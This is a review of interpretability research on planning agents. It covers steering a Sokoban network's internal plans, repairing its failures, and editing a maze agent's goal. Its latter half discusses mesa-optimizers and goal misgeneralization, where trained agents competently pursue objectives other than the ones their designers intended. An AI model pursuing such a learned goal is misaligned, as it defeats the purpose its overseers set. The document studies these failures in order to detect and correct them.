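Here the older method would have made the same change. If the square starts at *h* = (−6, 0) instead, its logit is −18 and has to rise by 50 to reach 32. The formula does this by adding *p* twice, which gives (0, 8). Adding *p* once would give (−3, 4), with a logit of 7. If the logit is already above 32, the formula changes nothing, while the older method still changes *h*.

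The researchers also set the logits of the competing answers to zero. For example, to make a box go up, they raise the logit for "up" to α and zero the logits for "down", "left", "right" and the answer that no box will leave the square.

They tried this at steps throughout the hard levels, with four kinds of probe. Two predict the directions in which boxes and the agent will leave each square. The other two predict which box the agent will push next and which target it will fill next.

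| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average effect is the share of edits that produced the intended move. For the more lenient best-case effect, the researchers tried all three directions the agent was not going to choose at each position, and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock, meaning a push that leaves a box stuck.

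If each of three attempts had an independent 49.3% chance of success, at least one would work 87% of the time. The same calculation gives 20% for the agent probe. The best-case figures are close to these, so they don't show that the edits were more reliable than the averages suggest. Someone trying to send a box in one particular direction should expect to succeed about half the time.

### Where the edits fail

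Some of the failures seem to come from the network's defences against deadlocks. The agent can push a box away from a wall only by getting behind it, which the wall usually prevents. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the agent tended not to follow an edit that would push a box against a wall if the box had to leave the wall again to reach its target. They introduced the best-case score to allow for this. The defence keeps a careless edit from making a level unsolvable, but it also means that the arrow on one square does not by itself determine what the agent does.

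When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it. In a nearly empty level, they dictated the first four pushes of a roundabout route. The agent made all four, then switched to a shorter route at the fifth step.

Strengthening the intervention does not solve the problem. The researchers searched for the best strength, α, for each probe and settled on 30 for box directions and 10 for agent directions. Above the useful range, the agent began to act at random.

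They suspect that the replanning and the resistance to deadlocks have the same cause. They edited only the square where the box, target or agent was at the time, so the rest of the board still contained the old plan, and the network was left with two contradictory plans.

### Why a good predictor can steer badly

How accurately a probe predicts is evidently a poor guide to how well it steers the agent. The "next box" probe predicts better than the agent-direction probe but steers worse, and both steer much worse than the box-direction probe.

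Edits based on a probe can be weak or have no effect, partly because the probe is trained only to predict. Suppose two activations are nearly always equal, but only one of them affects the agent's moves. A probe could predict the moves equally well from either activation or from both together. If it uses both equally, half of any edit goes into an activation that does nothing. If it uses only the activation that does nothing, the edit has no effect, and researchers could not have predicted this from the probe's accuracy.

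In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier probes performed poorly on the same network because they gave weight both to the path channels, which carry the plan, and to channels that merely tend to be active at the same time. They write that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation".

A probe can also find a copy of the information rather than the original. While the agent is pushing a box, its next move follows from the box's route, and the arrows for its own route are largely copied from the box's. Editing a copy has little effect if the network can restore it from the original.

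This may explain why edits to the agent's path worked almost every time for Bush and colleagues and hardly ever for Taufeeque and colleagues. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent is walking when it chooses between the paths, so no box constrains its next step. The edits also covered the whole short path, and the level offered an easy alternative. On the hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed a single square, often in the middle of a push, and tried to induce moves that might not have been useful. The two groups also studied separately trained networks, which could account for some of the difference.

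### Editing the channels directly

Once researchers know which channels carry the plan, they can edit only those channels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) did this at 10,000 steps of play. Editing the box-movement and agent-movement channels together changed the agent's action 88.1% of the time. Editing only the box-movement channels changed it 86.3% of the time, and editing only the agent-movement channels changed it 53.2% of the time. The last figure is low partly because the researchers included steps where the agent was pushing a box, when the agent-movement channels have little influence.

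These scores count a success if the agent took any alternative action, so the fair comparison is with the probes' best-case figures of 82.5% and 20.7%. Comparing 88.1% with the 49.3% average would make the channels look far better than they are.

On the fair comparison, the advantage for boxes is small, and the margins of error overlap (about two points for the channels and two and a half for the probe). The probe was also tested on hard levels, while the channel study used medium ones unless it specified otherwise. The improvement for the agent's own moves, from 20.7% to 53.2%, is too large to dismiss on these grounds, so it is better evidence that the probe interventions changed the wrong parts of the agent's activations.

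### Overriding a move and changing a plan

Edits to the channels closest to the output worked most often. Editing the four channels that mark the next move at the agent's square worked 98.9% of the time, and editing the four that copy this move across the whole board worked 99.7%.

These numbers confirm that the researchers know how the network turns its plan into an action, but not that they can control the plan. An edit at this stage replaces one move and leaves the path channels unchanged, so from the next step the network's moves again come from the old arrows, updated for the new position. An operator could get the same result without interpretability by replacing the network's chosen move with a different one.

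Changing a plan should alter later moves that nobody edited. The 88.1% figure is therefore also limited evidence, because it covers only the agent's next action. Bush and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they required the agent to complete the level by the new route, although they kept suppressing the short route as the agent moved.

In a smaller experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) changed an agent's route with only a brief edit. In a level with two equally good paths, the agent normally walked three steps to the right, turned back and went left. When the researchers added arrows along one of the paths at the first step, the agent took that path and didn't turn back. This is probably because the network's winner-takes-all mechanism enlarges small leads, so a brief edit can permanently settle the choice between closely matched paths.

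A single edit was also enough when Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) wrote two nearly finished routes into the network's starting memory. The network kept the longer one. That route was almost complete, unlike the four dictated pushes in the nearly empty level, and the network had no earlier plan to return to. This fits the suspicion that single-square edits fade because the rest of the board conflicts with them. If so, a lasting change would require rewriting most of a route at once, but the evidence for this comes from one specially built level. The published success rates on ordinary levels are all for single moves.

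## Can the mechanism explain the agent's failures and repair them?

The network that Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained solves 99.3% of new levels of the kind it trained on, but only 76.6% of a harder set, the medium levels. It cannot run on larger boards without a change to its design, and even then it fails when a box has to travel a long way. Researchers have proposed a cause for each of these problems and tried a repair.

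### Moving before the plan is ready

The agent loses some levels within its first few moves. In one medium level, it begins by pushing a box one square to the right. It then pushes a second box towards its target, which cuts a third box off from the only target left for that box. If the agent has six thinking steps before it moves, it deals with the second box first and solves the level.

Six thinking steps raise the share of medium levels that the agent solves by a net 4.7 percentage points. Of all medium levels, 6.87% go from failed to solved and 2.23% go from solved to failed. The agent originally failed about 23% of the levels, so the extra steps fix roughly three in ten of its failures.

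In the rescued levels, the agent without thinking time puts its first box on a target about four steps too early, probably because its plan is still forming. An agent that moves at once may follow a good route for one box before it has planned for the others. Taufeeque and colleagues are "moderately confident" in this explanation.

The benefit of extra thinking time shrinks slightly beyond 16 steps. The agent solves one level with up to 16 thinking steps but fails it with 32 or more.

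The agent's haste makes some sense given the rewards in training. Waiting for six extra steps lowers the reward by 0.6, and on ordinary levels it could help only with the 0.7% that the agent fails. Turning a failure into a success adds at most about 23 to the reward (a thirty-step solution scores 11, and 120 wasted steps score −12), so the average gain would be less than 0.2 per level. Waiting therefore raises the average reward only if the agent does it mainly on the levels that need it.

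### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent has learned to wait in roughly this way. Early in some levels, it walks in a loop and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though each step lowers its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) call this pacing, and argue that training encouraged it because it gives the network time to plan. Half of the loops begin by about the fourth step, according to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' slides for a talk on this research, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

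The plan is usually worse than normal when the agent starts pacing in a loop. On hard levels, the box-direction probe had an F1 of 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same step in levels where the agent was not pacing. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops, 60% faster than the 0.60 points per step elsewhere. This difference may partly reflect the worse starting plan, which had more room to improve, because the comparison matched the two groups by time step and not by plan quality.

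Better evidence came from giving the agent time to think without looping. Six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the loops in the first five steps. The researchers also made the agent stand still when it was about to begin a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as it would have made after the loop for at least 30 steps, so the loop had evidently contributed little except time.

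They also trained new versions of the network with a no-op action that leaves the agent where it is. Moving still carried a penalty of 0.1 per step, while the no-op penalty was between 0.05 and 0.1. The agent used the no-op more often when its penalty was lower, but the total number of steps it spent on loops and no-ops stayed roughly constant. This suggests that most loops gave the agent more time to plan, since an agent that was merely lost would have had no reason to switch to standing still when the penalty for doing so fell.

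Reducing the penalty for waiting did not make the agent less hasty. The agent replaced loops with no-ops but did not spend more time thinking overall. Solve rates for these versions ranged from 60% to 70%. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as similar performance, but the 10-point difference is about twice the gain from thinking steps.

It is also unclear how the network triggers a loop. A probe for whether the agent was pacing had an F1 of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The network may have no internal signal for stalling, and the agent may wander when no part of its plan is strong enough to follow.

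### Supplying the missing part of the plan

If the agent fails because its plan is incomplete, supplying the missing part should work as well as giving it more time to think. This fits Bush and colleagues' results on their 200 corridor levels, where adding a single arrow could replace thinking time.

Bush and colleagues report success rates for these edits only in charts, which cover each layer and a range of edit strengths. The 200 levels are rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

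The edits are more useful for confirming the diagnosis than for repairing the agent, because the researchers built the levels and knew which arrow was missing. On an unfamiliar level, someone would have to work out the right first move before writing it in, and could then just tell the agent to make that move. Thinking steps are more practical because nobody has to know the solution.

It is hard to choose how many thinking steps to give an agent. Bush and colleagues' agent needed more as the corridors got longer, and Taufeeque and colleagues' agent needed 128 on one much larger puzzle. A fixed number will waste computation on some levels and be too small for others.

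### Boards larger than ten by ten

The training boards are ten squares by ten, including the outer walls. The convolutional layers can process a board of any size because they apply the same weights at every square. But the part of the network that chooses the move only works on ten-by-ten boards, because it has separate weights for each square. This part contains about 0.8 million of the network's 1.29 million parameters.

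Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a much simpler version that has only 135 parameters. They had found that probes can read the agent's next move from the last layer at any square. They ran these probes across the whole board and combined the results using a few weights, fitted on 3,000 ordinary levels to imitate the old output. The replacement matches the original on 77.9% of moves in medium levels.

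With this change, and no further training of the convolutional layers, the network solved a 13×17 level from a collection of puzzles for human players. The researchers tested it on more than a thousand such puzzles:

| Board | Levels | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side longer than 10 | 486 | 221 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 203 | 38 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 484 | 64 | 13% |

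The largest boards the agent solved have almost four times the area of a training board, so the planning method in its convolutional layers is not limited to the training board size.

The fall from 45% to 13% doesn't isolate the effect of board size, because the puzzles also differ in difficulty. The network solved 74% of the larger boards in one easy collection and none of the 48 larger boards in another. The researchers also had difficulty with the collections that the network failed on. The new output stage probably causes some failures too, since it differs from the old one on more than a fifth of moves and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable.

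### Routes that fade

To find the limits of the enlarged network, Taufeeque and colleagues built zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to push boxes through long vertical lanes to reach targets on the far side. The path is long but involves no difficult choices. The network solved these levels up to 15×15 and failed every larger one, pushing boxes through some of the lanes but never finding the complete path.

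No number of thinking steps fixed this failure, although it resembles other cases in which the agent needs more time to finish its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found the cause by examining the path channels on a large, 40×40 version of the dead-end level they had used to study backtracking. The activations along the route weakened with distance, and the plan stopped after 10 to 15 squares. On the small training boards, the kernels that extend routes had never needed to carry a plan much further than that.

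A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each square passes on 90% of its activation to the next. After 15 squares, 0.9¹⁵ or about 21% is left, and after 40 squares, less than 2%. Extra time doesn't help, because the signal fades with distance and is too weak to continue the route. If all the weights are 20% larger, each square passes on 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times its activation, and the signal no longer fades. (The real network has limits that stop activations from growing forever.)

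The researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, a method they call weight steering. The network could then solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25 without retraining. It also solved the dead-end level at 40×40, whereas the original network solved it at 20×20 but failed at 30×30.

A larger factor can extend routes further, but it also makes the network brittle. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. The useful range therefore seems narrow, probably because stronger kernels preserve wrong routes as well as right ones.

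The repair was less targeted than the explanation predicts. If routes fade because the path channels pass on too little activation, strengthening only those channels' kernels should be enough. But scaling all the kernels that feed the hidden state worked better than either doing that or scaling every weight in the network. Other channels must also help sustain a long plan, possibly including some of the 21 that nobody has been able to label.

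Even with the stronger weights, the activations fade again on much larger boards, so the repair did not remove the limit. The successes all come from two hand-built designs at different sizes, and the appendix does not report how the altered network performs on ordinary levels. That omission matters for practical use because stronger kernels might make the agent worse at the short routes it already handles well.

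### Failures without a known cause

Some failures remain unexplained. With six thinking steps, the agent still fails about 19% of medium levels. In one level from the training set, it puts a box on a target, takes it off to make room for a second box, and keeps swapping the two indefinitely when it should have sent one of them to a different target. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) report that this behaviour is rare and offer no repair.

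Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that the network processes each box separately and has no single representation of the whole position. This may explain the failure, because two boxes could both have a good route to the same target. But the network usually resolves such conflicts, as Bush and colleagues saw when they watched its plans develop, and nobody has traced why it fails to do so here.

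Small changes to a level, such as moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change which plan the network chooses, even when they don't affect which plan is best. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain this from the mechanisms they have found.

### Would more training have worked as well?

Looking inside the network contributed different amounts to each repair. Guez and colleagues knew that thinking steps helped before anyone had found the plan, and researchers later used probes to explain why. The limit on board size was obvious from the network's design, but researchers needed to know where the network represents the next move to get around the limit with so little effort. The fading routes are the clearest success for mechanistic understanding, because the failure looked like a shortage of time from behaviour alone, but the path channels pointed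 to a different cause and remedy.

None of these papers compares its repairs with the obvious alternative of training the network on the levels it fails. For large boards, this would mean giving the network an output stage that works at any size and including bigger levels in its training. This training might well outperform weight steering, since it could adjust each kernel separately instead of multiplying them all by the same number.

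Indirect evidence suggests that further training may reduce haste on medium levels. Between one billion and two billion training steps, the solve rate on these levels rose from 70.4% to 76.6%, a larger gain than the 4.7 points from thinking time. The benefit of thinking time also declined slowly after the first 200 million steps. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) suggest that the network was getting better at judging when to think. On hard levels the benefit did not decline, so more training of the same kind may not remove haste there.

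The repairs needed less data than the original training, which took two billion steps of play. Thinking steps and weight steering need no new training data, and the new output stage needed only 3,000 levels.

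## Can an agent's goal be changed while its planning is left intact?

All the edits and repairs so far left the Sokoban agent with the same goal, getting boxes onto targets. They would not help if an agent had the wrong goal, because better planning would only make it more effective at pursuing that goal. Such an agent needs an edit that changes its goal without damaging its ability to plan.

### A goal of the network's own

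Training searches for a network that scores well on an objective the designers chose. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers the possibility that the resulting network also searches, using an objective of its own, and calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) quotes that paper's definition of an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system".

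The network's objective only has to match the designers' objective during training. If every target in the training levels is red, a network that searches for ways to get boxes onto red squares would earn full reward, and nobody would notice the difference until a level had blue targets. Researchers call choosing a good training objective the outer alignment problem, and getting the network to adopt it the inner alignment problem.

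Goal misgeneralization is a broader idea than mesa-optimization because it describes only how an agent behaves. An agent could competently pursue the wrong goal through a collection of habits, without any search. This matters for editing because, unlike a mesa-optimizer, a collection of habits may not contain an objective that someone could replace.

### Retargeting the search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposed using this feature of mesa-optimizers to align them. The proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", assumes that the AI has learned a concept that matches something people would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. This is plausible if there are "natural abstractions", concepts that very different minds would arrive at by studying the same world. The proposal also assumes that the AI has a general-purpose search process that takes its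 target as an input, much as a navigation system can find a route to any address.

If both assumptions hold, researchers would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to target the concept. The AI would keep its planning skill and use it for the new goal.

Setting the AI's objective directly would eliminate the inner alignment problem, though somebody would still have to choose the right objective. Wentworth expects that researchers would have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search is still forming, so that a misaligned system doesn't emerge before they intervene. He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

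### Skill that belongs to the old goal

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised several objections in the comments on Wentworth's essay. One is that a search process may contain shortcuts that work only for its original goal. Shah's example is A\*, the algorithm that Taufeeque and colleagues compared with the Sokoban network. A\* decides which position *n* to examine next by adding the cost of getting there, *g*, to an estimate of the remaining cost, *h*, and choosing the position with the lowest total:

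*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with its target ten squares to the right. Every square on the right has a total of 10, because each step adds one to *g* and subtracts one from *h*. The squares on the left have totals of 12, 14 and so on, so A\* ignores them and examines only ten squares. If someone then moves the target to the left end of the corridor but leaves *h* unchanged, A\* will examine all ten squares on the right before any on the left. This only doubles the work in a corridor, but a misleading estimate could make the search impractical in a large maze.

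Wentworth replied that an AI could generate new estimates for each goal by ignoring some of the problem's constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, for example, the distance to any square is the straight-line distance. Many shortcuts also depend on the environment rather than the goal. Another commenter was unconvinced. If the chess engine Stockfish were asked to maximise the largest number of pawns it has at any point in a game, they argued, its methods for judging whether a move is likely to win would be useless, as would its table of solved endgames.

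The Sokoban network probably has some skills that would work for any goal and others that are specific to its current one. Its plan extension kernels encode how boxes move, which would be useful for any destination. Its ability to avoid deadlocks may be more specific, because pushing a box into a corner is a mistake only if the corner isn't a target.

Shah also argued that most of an AI's skill may lie in generating plans. No computer can compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so an AI might generate ten good ones, or a million, and pick the best. If researchers changed only how it picks, the AI would still generate plans for the old goal, then choose whichever best suited the new one. Wentworth replied that a useful search process calls itself on smaller problems, each with its own target, so it must be able to generate plans for many different targets. Researchers would then need to change only the outermost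 target. Shah accepted that an AI could work this way, but expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

### No clear search, or no clear target

Researchers might also find no search process that they can separate from the rest of the network. A textbook search algorithm takes its target as a distinct input. NicholasKees and janus point out that a learned search might work through constraints or abstract concepts instead of complete plans, and that nobody knows what form its target would take. They also give reasons to doubt that transformers, the networks behind most language models, search at all. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each prediction, and it has to learn a subroutine separately in each layer that needs it. A large collection of heuristics might be easier to learn than search.

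There is some reason to think an agent's goal can be changed without disrupting its planning. A search process that splits problems into smaller ones has to keep changing its own target, so training would favour keeping the target separate from the machinery that uses it. Wentworth adds that an AI without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous, but this is less reassuring, because nobody has shown that dangerous capabilities require such a search.

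The remaining difficulty is that a target such as "what the user intends" is not precise, unlike a square on a board. An AI's concept of it might be accurate in familiar cases but badly wrong in the unusual ones that a powerful search would find. The concept might also stop making sense when the AI revises its understanding of the world. Wentworth expects that researchers will have to build the target from the AI's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and thinks "user intention" is more likely to work than "human values". To address the risk of error, he prefers targets that fail gracefully and suggests using the method on moderately intelligent systems.

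### The mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

The closest experiment to Wentworth's proposal has a much simpler target, a piece of cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained for research on goal misgeneralization. The agent is a mouse controlled by a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters, which takes the whole maze as input and has no memory.

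During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When it was placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. In some mazes it did neither. The mouse could still navigate mazes well, so the problem seemed to be its goal rather than a lack of skill.

These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to each square. The routes to the cheese and the corner often begin together and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. In 5,239 mazes with such a square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The researchers could predict this outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the path length from the decision square to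 the cheese.

The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced prediction accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other distances reduced it by less than one percentage point. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was near its usual place in training. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the surroundings determine which one it pursues. This fits the data, but the predictions were only 11 points more accurate than always guessing "cheese", so much of the mouse's choice remains unexplained.

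### Moving the cheese inside the network

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To test whether these channels carried the cheese's location, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but they must carry something else too, or the second figure would be close to zero.

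The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels, channel 55, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even when that meant ignoring real cheese.

They measured this effect with a score based on the direct route to the chosen square. If the network gives the correct moves along that route probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

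In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all squares was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a weaker edit to all 11 channels. These scores are not success rates, because a mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.695 would follow a ten-step route without error about 3% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour.

The edits worked best near the route from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner, and less well farther from it. One researcher informally estimated that the mouse would reach the top left of the largest mazes about 50% of the time and the bottom right about 14%. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

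### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also made steering vectors for the whole layer. To compute the cheese vector, they recorded the activations with the mouse at the start of a maze, removed the cheese, recorded them again, and took the difference:

*v* = *a*(with cheese) − *a*(without cheese)

They then subtracted *v* from the layer's activations at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese. In an early analysis of 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

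The researchers made the top-right vector through a similar comparison. They altered a maze so that its open squares reached further into the top-right corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. The two vectors could also be combined to make the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

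But these edits make the misgeneralization worse. Correcting it would require strengthening the mouse's pursuit of cheese or weakening its attraction to the corner. Neither adding the cheese vector nor subtracting the top-right vector had the desired effect, so the published vectors can remove the intended goal but not restore it.

A later analysis of the same network came closer to a correction. It found channels in the last convolutional layer that signal particular moves. For example, when channel 121 is strongly active, the mouse nearly always goes up. In mazes like those used in training, the cheese is almost always in that direction when this happens. When the cheese is elsewhere, the channel often signals a move toward the corner, and the mouse still follows it. The last stage of the network works as it did in training, so at least part of the fault is in whatever activates the channel.

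Setting channel 121 to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. This shows that the channel affects the mouse's moves, but it is a limited repair. The mouse rarely needs to go up in such mazes, so suppressing a signal to go up was likely to improve its success rate whatever its goal was. A real correction would also have to work when the cheese was at the top.

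### A new goal or a false belief?

The edits to the maze network may have changed where the mouse goes without changing its goal. Similarly, a woman who wants coffee might walk across town because a friend has wrongly told her that the nearest café is closed.

Much of the evidence supports this interpretation. The 11 channels encode where the cheese is, and a false signal in them attracts the mouse as real cheese would. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, which would be strange if the vector represented a general desire for cheese. Adding the vector would have no effect if it only supplied information the network already had about the cheese. Even the top-right vector might work by making the network register an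 open path into the corner.

The best counterargument is that the network may have no desire for cheese apart from these channels and the circuits that read them. If those circuits just move the mouse towards whatever square the channels mark, the marked square is its goal in the only sense that applies. Changing that square would then be a small version of Wentworth's proposal, which also sets the input to an existing process. Saying that the change gives the network a false belief assumes it has a separate, lasting desire for cheese, and nobody has located one. In a few mazes, subtracting the cheese vector also has a different effect from hiding the cheese, so blindness to the cheese can't be the full explanation.

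One test of whether an edit changed the mouse's goal is whether it carries over to new situations. If researchers had changed the goal from cheese to keys, the mouse should go to the key in any maze, wherever the key was. A single maze isn't enough, because the mouse would make the same moves whether its goal or only its destination had changed. The edit to channel 55 fails this test because a person has to choose a new square for every maze. It changes the mouse's destination but not how the mouse chooses destinations, so it is more like a false belief than a new goal. The top-right vector does better because it often works in mazes other than the one it came from. But the mouse was already attracted to the corner, so the vector changes the balance between existing goals.

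The difference would matter more in a more capable agent. An agent with a false belief might notice evidence against it and return to its original goal, much as the Sokoban agent returned to a better route when researchers stopped imposing a poor one.

The maze experiments also do not test Wentworth's main assumption. Mini and colleagues showed that the network tracks the cheese, but not that it searches for a route or represents one in advance. The Sokoban network is a better place to look for a goal that a planner uses.

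### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) argue that their Sokoban network proves that agents can be mesa-optimizers. They identify the process that builds its plans, and they call the activations in its path channels a learned value function. They compare these activations to a Q function, which estimates how much reward will follow a particular action in a particular situation.

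They also argue that this value function differs from the reward used in training. Their evidence is the level in which the network chose a 13-square route over a 7-square one, although the six extra pushes would reduce its reward by about 0.6.

The claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer only partly follows. The network develops several possible routes and chooses between them, which is a reasonable match for the search in Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But the definition also requires an explicit objective, and the network's marks on the targets could equally represent a belief about where the targets are. The strength of a route's activation is also a poor measure of how good the outcome would be, because it depends partly on how the route was put together.

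The test with two routes does not show that the network's goal differs from the one its designers intended, either. The network may have no preference for short routes, or "take whichever connects first" may be its method of finding them, and the researchers made that method fail by filling in most of both routes in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity, in which the same behaviour can come from an unusual goal or from a flawed way of pursuing an ordinary one. The test also used only one level.

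Taufeeque and colleagues rightly call the difference benign, because the agent still puts boxes on targets. Their network is therefore a mesa-optimizer only under a loose definition, and it doesn't show the danger that made people worry about mesa-optimizers.

The agent may still be a good subject for a real test of retargeting, because the weights that respond to targets are partly separate from the weights that extend routes. Researchers could try changing only the first group, so that routes began and ended at some other kind of square. Unlike the edit to channel 55, this change would apply to every level without further intervention. If the agent then pushed boxes to the new squares and still avoided deadlocks, its goal would have changed while its planning stayed intact. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report an experiment of this kind.

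### Getting the goal right in training

An agent's goal needs editing only if training produced the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training often does. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. If returns range from 0 to 1, an agent that always goes to the corner averages at most 0.01 below the best possible return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce this agent.

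Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary gives it more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The researchers prove that if training brings the agent's worst-case regret within a small margin of the lowest possible, its return will be within the same margin of the best return on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the adversary can find the levels that matter and that the reward in them is correct.

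Adversaries are less reliable in practice. In a maze game with the cheese usually in the top-left corner, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods produced the right goal with only 1% of such levels, and some with fewer. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training, because it used the agent's highest return so far as its estimate of the best possible return, and the agent rarely did well by chance.

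Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that has learned the wrong goal may keep it even after being trained again on the right one. They trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them again with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes that each contained two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The agent had never been trained to find most of these objects.

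The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, and the difference between two scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. After the second stage of training, agents still valued colours and shapes from the first. If the objects from the two stages shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the new object's other feature less than they otherwise would have.

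Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which an agent gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training raises both values until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2, all values start at 0, and the agent learns about colour and shape equally fast. After training on a red cross, "red" and "cross" each have a value of 1. A black cross is then already worth 1, so training on black crosses adds only 1 more, split equally between "black" and "cross". This leaves "cross" at 1.5, "red" at 1 and "black" at 0.5. Given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, the agent will prefer the red one, even though it was trained most recently on black objects.

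The full model also allows for features that agents learn at different speeds or confuse with one another. It uses ten values per agent and 57 settings shared by all 298 agents. When fitted to agents with one stage of training, it could predict the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the example suggests. The agents were small convolutional networks, each trained only once, in a single kind of maze.

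These results support Mini and colleagues' view that an agent can have several goals of different strengths. They also suggest that the value an agent gives to "red" would be a better thing to edit than a marker for the cheese's location, because changing it would affect the agent's choices in every maze, as a new goal should. However, Brown and Young inferred these values from the agents' behaviour, and a network may not store them where researchers could change them separately.

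## Do chess networks and language models also form internal plans?

Most of the evidence so far comes from one network design playing one puzzle, where a plan is easy to find because the network has a value for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues also found the same arrows in DRCs of other shapes, including one with a single layer that runs nine times before each move. That network solved 84.9% of new levels, although thinking steps let it solve only another 0.8% of medium levels. They also report signs of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a simplified version of the arcade game, and in the ResNet described earlier. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

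Chess networks and language models are a harder test because they are much larger and many were built to be used rather than studied.

### Looking past the opponent's reply

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, so engineers built its planning by hand, as they did for MuZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removes the search and studies the network that proposes moves. This network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. Even without search, its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2600.

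The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the DRC. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which copy information between squares. Each head has 4,096 numbers, one for every pair of squares, that determine how much information passes from one square to the other.

Jenner and colleagues needed positions that were hard to solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation. They kept only those that the full network solved and a weaker version of it could not, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate.

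If the network looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves there yet. The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the strong network's answer but hardly affected the weak one's. They then patched in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time.

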